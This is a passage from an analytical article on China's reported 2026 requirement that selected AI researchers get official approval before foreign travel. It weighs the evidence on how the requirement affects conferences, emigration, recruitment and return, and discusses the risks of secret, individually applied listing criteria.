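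The lack of known refusals is weak evidence that officials are lenient. Founders who are refused permission have good reason not to tell journalists, particularly if they have another request pending. Approved trips may also go unnoticed, because a researcher attending a conference is not obviously news. If someone decides not to apply, officials make no decision that could be reported.

Conference programmes are hard to use as evidence here, because an absence can have several explanations. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, according to The Standard's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, which gives no reason. The trip fell within the broader version of the official advice because France is an American ally, but DeepSeek had released its R1 model only weeks earlier, and Liang may have preferred to stay at work.

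The Journal had better evidence of official involvement in the case of another founder of a major Chinese AI start-up, who canceled a trip to the United States in 2024 after instructions from Beijing. The case also shows that officials were intervening in individual trips well before the May 2026 requirement, so a cancellation traced to officials may not be a result of that rule.

An absence after May 2026 would have even more possible explanations. The speaker might have failed to get a visa from the host country, been unable to retrieve a passport from an employer, or followed the 2025 advice without requesting approval. Some people might stay home because they expect a refusal, in which case the requirement would have kept them from travelling without any official refusing them.

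A public appearance abroad doesn't prove approval either, because the speaker may never have been on the list. Some researchers at Chinese companies work in foreign offices, and others appear by video. A paper with several authors may need only one presenter, so a company can be well represented even if its leading scientist can't leave China.

Attendance records would be more useful if they tracked the same people over time. For example, if ten senior researchers in China all attended conferences in Singapore in 2025 but only two went in 2026, the drop would suggest that something was keeping the others at home. If their junior colleagues still travelled, a company-wide budget cut would be a less likely cause. But the records still wouldn't show whether officials had refused permission or an employer had decided to keep its most valuable staff at home.

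A direct account would be much stronger evidence. A researcher could describe what she submitted and what answer she received, or a conference organiser could share an email that gives the reason for a cancellation. The account would also need to show that the person was on the list and that the authorities made the decision. If a company told the organiser only that its scientist was "unable to travel", the organiser wouldn't know who had stopped her.

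## What are the effects of choosing people individually, by unpublished criteria?

No known study has measured how the travel approval requirement affects recruitment, emigration or return. Commentators have predicted its effects since the day Bloomberg's story appeared, but almost all the available figures on where Chinese researchers work cover the period before May 2026.

Officials reportedly choose individuals instead of whole firms or ranks, and they don't publish their criteria. These are separate decisions. The best arguments for the method support choosing individuals, while most objections are to the secrecy.

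### The case for a short list

If officials want to keep know-how in China, they need to restrict the people who have it, because much of what an AI team learns never appears in its papers. Lizzi Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, calls this tacit knowledge, such as how to identify the most useful research questions. She said in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) that it moves with the researcher. Lee was worried about what the United States loses when Chinese scientists go home, but a Chinese official could make the same argument about an engineer leaving Alibaba.

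A few people may hold much of this knowledge. In a Hoover Institution study, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart counted 356 authors on DeepSeek's seven foundational papers up to April 2026, of whom only 31 appear on all seven. If those 31 know the most about how DeepSeek builds its models, officials could protect much of the company's know-how by restricting about one author in eleven. But authorship is a rough guide to what someone knows. Someone who joined last year and solved a hard training problem may know more that matters today than someone who played a small part in every paper.

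A rule based on job titles would restrict a finance vice-president but miss a junior engineer who trains models. A rule covering whole firms would also restrict accounting staff.

Nye and Sun (2026) report in *Beijing Entrenches Asymmetric Closed-Door Strategy* that some state employers require even ordinary staff to sign confidentiality pledges or find a colleague to act as guarantor before they travel. At a company as large as Alibaba, a similarly broad system would burden many people who have never trained a model.

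This advantage lasts only while the list stays short, and Beijing reportedly plans to expand it. A short list also restricts the people who probably have the most reason to travel, because leading researchers get more invitations abroad than most of their colleagues.

No named analyst is known to have defended the selection method itself. Alexander Yen, a doctoral student in international relations at Oxford, writes in *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) that the restrictions may help China "lock in key AI personnel", though he also calls such controls coercive and urges Western countries not to copy them. According to RSIS, Beijing views AI capability as a "non-portable asset", which explains why officials want to keep people in China but not why they keep the criteria secret.

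### Can staff tell where they stand?

Engineers can probably tell whether they are on the list now, because the authorities reportedly notify the people they add. Predicting whether officials will list them next year is much harder.

A lecturer at Zhejiang Normal University knows that promotion to associate professor will put her on the university's register, so she can visit her brother in Canada first or decide that the promotion is worth the restriction. An Alibaba engineer invited to help train the next Qwen model can't plan this way, because he might receive a notice within weeks, after his first big success, or never. If he turns the job down to be safe, the project loses a good engineer even though no official has restricted him.

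Officials could argue that publishing the criteria would let an engineer who plans to emigrate avoid the work that leads to a listing, and would show foreign recruiters which jobs China considers most sensitive. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some details secret, but it doesn't explain why officials couldn't tell a listed person how long the restriction is likely to last.

The uncertainty may also affect people who are not on the list. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes widespread online mockery in China of the AI restrictions and of new penalties for apps that gave small investors unlicensed access to foreign shares. Commenters summed up both with the phrase "money can't get out, and neither can people". HRIC's summary refers to a "ban" on overseas travel for key AI employees, which is stricter than the requirement Bloomberg described. If engineers heard a similar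 version, some may wrongly believe that they can't travel. However, online jokes are weak evidence of what engineers believe, and there are no known interviews with engineers in China about how the list has changed their plans.

### Will promising engineers leave early?

In May, Bloomberg predicted that engineers with global ambitions might have to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers. It repeated the prediction in September, according to InternetUA, and heise online included it in a summary of the May story. None of these accounts names or quotes an engineer who left for this reason.

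The prediction is plausible, and more so because officials choose people individually. Under a rule based on seniority, a 24-year-old could work in China for perhaps ten years and still be free to leave. If officials judge importance instead, they could restrict her travel after her first major result at 26. If she wants to keep the option of a career abroad, she has a reason to leave before officials notice her work. This reason is strongest for engineers who expect to do important work, the people China most wants to keep.

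However, emigrating also has drawbacks, and before May 2026 a shrinking share of researchers were choosing it. The Economist took a random sample of 600 papers from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and traced the education and careers of their almost 4,000 authors. Of those with a first degree from China, 68% had stayed in the country, up from 58% in 2022 and about a third in 2019. The Economist attributed the change partly to better Chinese universities and partly to funding cuts, visa uncertainty and suspicion in the United States. Getting an American visa may worry a young engineer more than the Chinese list does.

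These figures predate the rule, so they can serve only as a baseline for later comparisons. The rule could also increase the share who stay, because listed people who can't get permission to leave will remain in China whether or not they want to. A higher figure in 2027 therefore wouldn't show that they were content. A clearer sign of early departure would be more new graduates leaving while senior researchers stayed.

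Such a change would also take time to appear, because most authors at NeurIPS in December 2026 will have chosen their university or employer before Bloomberg published its story.

### Recruitment and return

Bloomberg also predicted that Chinese AI firms would find it harder to recruit and keep staff. The news site Semafor repeated the prediction and described fierce competition for talent inside China. ByteDance was offering its AI team special stock options to keep them from leaving, and a Chinese robotics startup had advertised a salary of $18 million for a chief scientist. These offers are not evidence that the travel restrictions made talent expensive. The list might even help employers, since a listed engineer is harder for a foreign company to hire.

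DeepSeek offers a partial test, because reports of travel restrictions on some of its staff date from March 2025. In the Hoover Institution study, the number of authors rose from 223 in the first five papers to 356 once Johnston and Zegart added the papers of December 2025 and April 2026. With at least 133 new authors, DeepSeek evidently still had no trouble finding contributors. But some of them may have joined before the restrictions, and DeepSeek became world-famous at about the same time, which would have attracted applicants anyway.

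The 31 people who appear on all seven papers contributed to the April 2026 model more than a year after the passport reports. They may have been happy to stay, or they may have stayed because leaving is hard when an employer holds your passport. Some may have left before the paper came out.

For researchers already abroad, the main question is whether to come back. Yen warns them that returning to China "can mean losing the freedom to leave". Because the criteria are unpublished, a Chinese researcher at Google who gets an offer from Alibaba can't find out how likely she is to end up on the list. The skills Alibaba wants to hire her for might also lead officials to list her.

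The best-known figure on return to China comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, for which Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) looked up 100 researchers of Chinese origin who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and worked at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The Economist and Times Higher Education both cite the 87 from this study, so their articles are not independent evidence for it.

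Few of the 100 returned to China, but of those who did, two, including Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, founded startups, and two took leading roles at large technology companies. If the list deterred only a handful of people like them from returning, the national figures would barely change, but China could lose a company like Moonshot.

Other figures seem to show much more return because they count different groups.

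| Source | Group | Result | Latest data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sheehan and Zhuang | 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers in the US in 2019 | 10 had moved to China | 2025 |
| The Economist | Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad | 28% had returned, up from 12% in 2019 | December 2025 |
| Hoover Institution | Internationally mobile DeepSeek authors | 70.3% ended up in China | April 2026 |
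| Times Higher Education | Scientists in all fields moving back to China | 1,409 in 2022, up from 31 in 2004 | 2022 |

Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who already had posts in the United States, many of whom had settled there. The Hoover figure covers people who worked on a Chinese company's papers, so it is unsurprising that most of them live in China. The Economist's 28% is probably the best baseline for return among Chinese AI researchers trained abroad. But it counts everyone who had returned by 2025, whenever they moved, so it would change slowly even if the list discouraged many people from returning.

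The available interviews also predate the rule. Early-career researchers who had recently gone home, or had moved back and forth, told The Economist that good jobs, interesting work and being near family outweighed long hours and fierce competition. The article doesn't mention travel restrictions, although the press had already reported the advice against visiting the United States and the passport controls at DeepSeek.

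In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a doctoral student at the University of Texas estimated that 70% of the AI researchers around them stayed in the United States and 30% went back to China, though this is one person's impression. KrASIA also reported that Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou were recruiting at NeurIPS, so Chinese companies were still looking for returnees after those earlier reports.

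Older university controls offer some evidence that travel restrictions don't always deter people. Returns to China across all fields rose steeply between 2004 and 2022, according to a Stanford research centre study cited by Times Higher Education. During those years, many Chinese universities required senior academics to get consent for private trips. But returning professors could read a university's rules before accepting a job there, so their experience is weak evidence about the effects of restrictions that nobody can look up in advance.

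Only one available figure extends past May 2026. Times Higher Education reported on 7 September that more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists had left American posts for China since January. Most were probably academics, and many may have accepted their new jobs before Bloomberg's story, so even this figure can't measure the effect of the AI list.

Secrecy will make the list's effects hard to study. Under a published rule for associate professors, researchers could compare people just above that rank with people just below it. Nobody outside the authorities can divide AI staff into listed and unlisted groups. If fewer people return in 2027, it will be hard to separate the list's effect from changes in pay, American visa policy or the wider Chinese economy.

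Some analysts quoted in coverage of the curbs were also talking about other things. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told the Chinese-language newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" in retaining talent. According to Nusca, Ma said this earlier in May, before the news about the list.

Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, warned that China's new controls could erode confidence and speed up capital flight. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thought restricting skilled workers would do more damage than restricting money. Prior took both comments from DW's coverage of the September exit rules and capital controls. Garcia-Herrero's argument applies better to the AI list, because she worried that engineers would refuse overseas jobs for fear of an indefinite ban. An engineer who might be listed during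 a visit home has a similar reason to refuse a posting to Singapore.

### The risk of arbitrary listing

Suppose a founder turns down money from a city government's investment fund and receives a travel notice a month later. Officials may have already planned to list her, or someone may have wanted to punish her for refusing. She can't show that they misapplied a criterion she has never seen. No report describes such a case, but the secret criteria would make one hard to detect.

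HRIC wrote in its May report that the restrictions signal "a new level of control over private industry". Nye and Sun, who published their analysis eleven days before Bloomberg's story, found that mentions of exit bans in an official database of court judgments roughly doubled each year between 2021 and 2024. The count covers civil and criminal cases of every kind and depends on which judgments the courts publish. The increase shows wider use of exit bans, but it isn't evidence that the AI list has been misused.

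Defenders of individual selection could reply that any judgement of expertise involves discretion. Publishing the phrase "critical importance to the country" would do little to limit that discretion, because officials could still apply it to almost anyone. A clear threshold, such as a job grade, would be easier to check but would bring back the problem of restricting a vice-president while missing the engineer who has the expertise.

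Better procedures would help more than a published definition. Officials could give each listing an end date and allow a review by someone who took no part in the original decision. Neither step would require publishing names or technical details. The secrecy law's declassification period already sets a similar time limit for people who leave secret-bearing posts.
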